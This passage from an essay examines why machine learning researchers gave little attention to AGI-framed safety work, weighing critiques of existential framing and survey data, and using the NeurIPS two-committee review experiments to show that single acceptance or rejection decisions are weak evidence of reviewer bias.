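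A rival explanation for why practitioners paid little attention is that the problem lay in the theory itself rather than its presentation. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) asks "why aren't we scared?" and answers that alignment researchers had failed to separate "strategic" catastrophes from "agnostic" ones, which it considers safe. It argues that a theory with no limits on where it applies is empty, and claims to prove that most learning algorithms in use at the time did not have the dangerous kind of problem. Someone persuaded by this argument would reject much of the AGI literature, however well written, and would want a more precise definition rather than a more familiar example.

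### Does existential framing exclude people?

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh make the broader case against an AGI framing in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They object to the view that work on AI safety must involve existential risk. They think this view could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field and make people who doubt predictions of existential risk resist safety measures in general.

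To support this, they review a large body of mostly peer-reviewed research and find extensive work on practical problems such as robustness and interpretability. They conclude that the field should accept many motivations. Their review is good evidence that AI safety is already broader than its most alarming arguments. But a review of published papers cannot identify researchers who left the field or never joined because of talk about extinction. They say such exclusion may happen, but their method doesn't measure how often it does.

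The survey results are mixed. Some of the researchers who rated texts for Gates and Burns disliked the emphasis on existential risk. Yet Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought people generally overstate them. Many experts seem to consider the subject legitimate but doubt the strongest claims about it. They might welcome a cautious paper about AGI and reject one that treats disaster as likely.

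### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers often disagree about the same paper, so even knowing exactly what researchers think would not explain a particular acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 by sending about a tenth of its submissions, 166 papers, to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43, or 26%. NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, and the committees disagreed on 23%. The organisers estimated that about half the list of accepted papers would change if they reran the review process.

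Because most submissions are rejected, a disagreement rate of 23% can mean that one committee rejects nearly half of the papers another accepts. Suppose two committees each accept 250 of the same 1,000 papers and disagree on 230. Each then accepts 115 papers that the other rejects, or 46% of the papers it accepts. If both had chosen 250 papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 375, so review is considerably better than random selection but far from consistent.

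The same figures apply to a comparison of framings. One committee could receive a paper with a machine learning introduction while another receives the same paper with an introduction about superintelligence. Even if the introduction made no difference to anyone, there would be a chance of 115 in 1,000, or about one in nine, that the first committee would accept the paper and the second would reject it. An outsider who knew only the two decisions could easily mistake this for prejudice against AGI.

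A single acceptance or rejection is weak evidence about whether reviewers are prejudiced against AGI framing, even if they are. Suppose a borderline paper has a 50% chance of acceptance with a neutral introduction, but a 40% chance with an AGI framing if reviewers hold that framing against the author. If someone initially thinks such a penalty is as likely as not, a rejection of the AGI version raises the probability of a penalty only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. An acceptance lowers it to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. For this reason alone, the rejection and later acceptance of the paper by Ngo and colleagues would be hard to interpret even if they had not revised it in between.

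Review decisions are also an imperfect guide to whether other researchers use the work. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared reviewers' scores with citations and found that, among the papers NeurIPS had accepted, those with higher scores were not cited more. A framing that impressed reviewers would therefore not necessarily have made a paper more influential.

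No experiment published by October 2026 seems to have given reviewers the same paper or abstract with only its motivation changed. The two-committee design could be adapted for this by giving each committee a different introduction to the same paper. A simple trial that showed each paper with only one of the two introductions would need about 390 papers per framing to reliably detect a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40%. NeurIPS duplicated nearly 900 submissions in 2021, so a large conference could handle a trial of this size, but only a small share of its submissions could plausibly be motivated either way.
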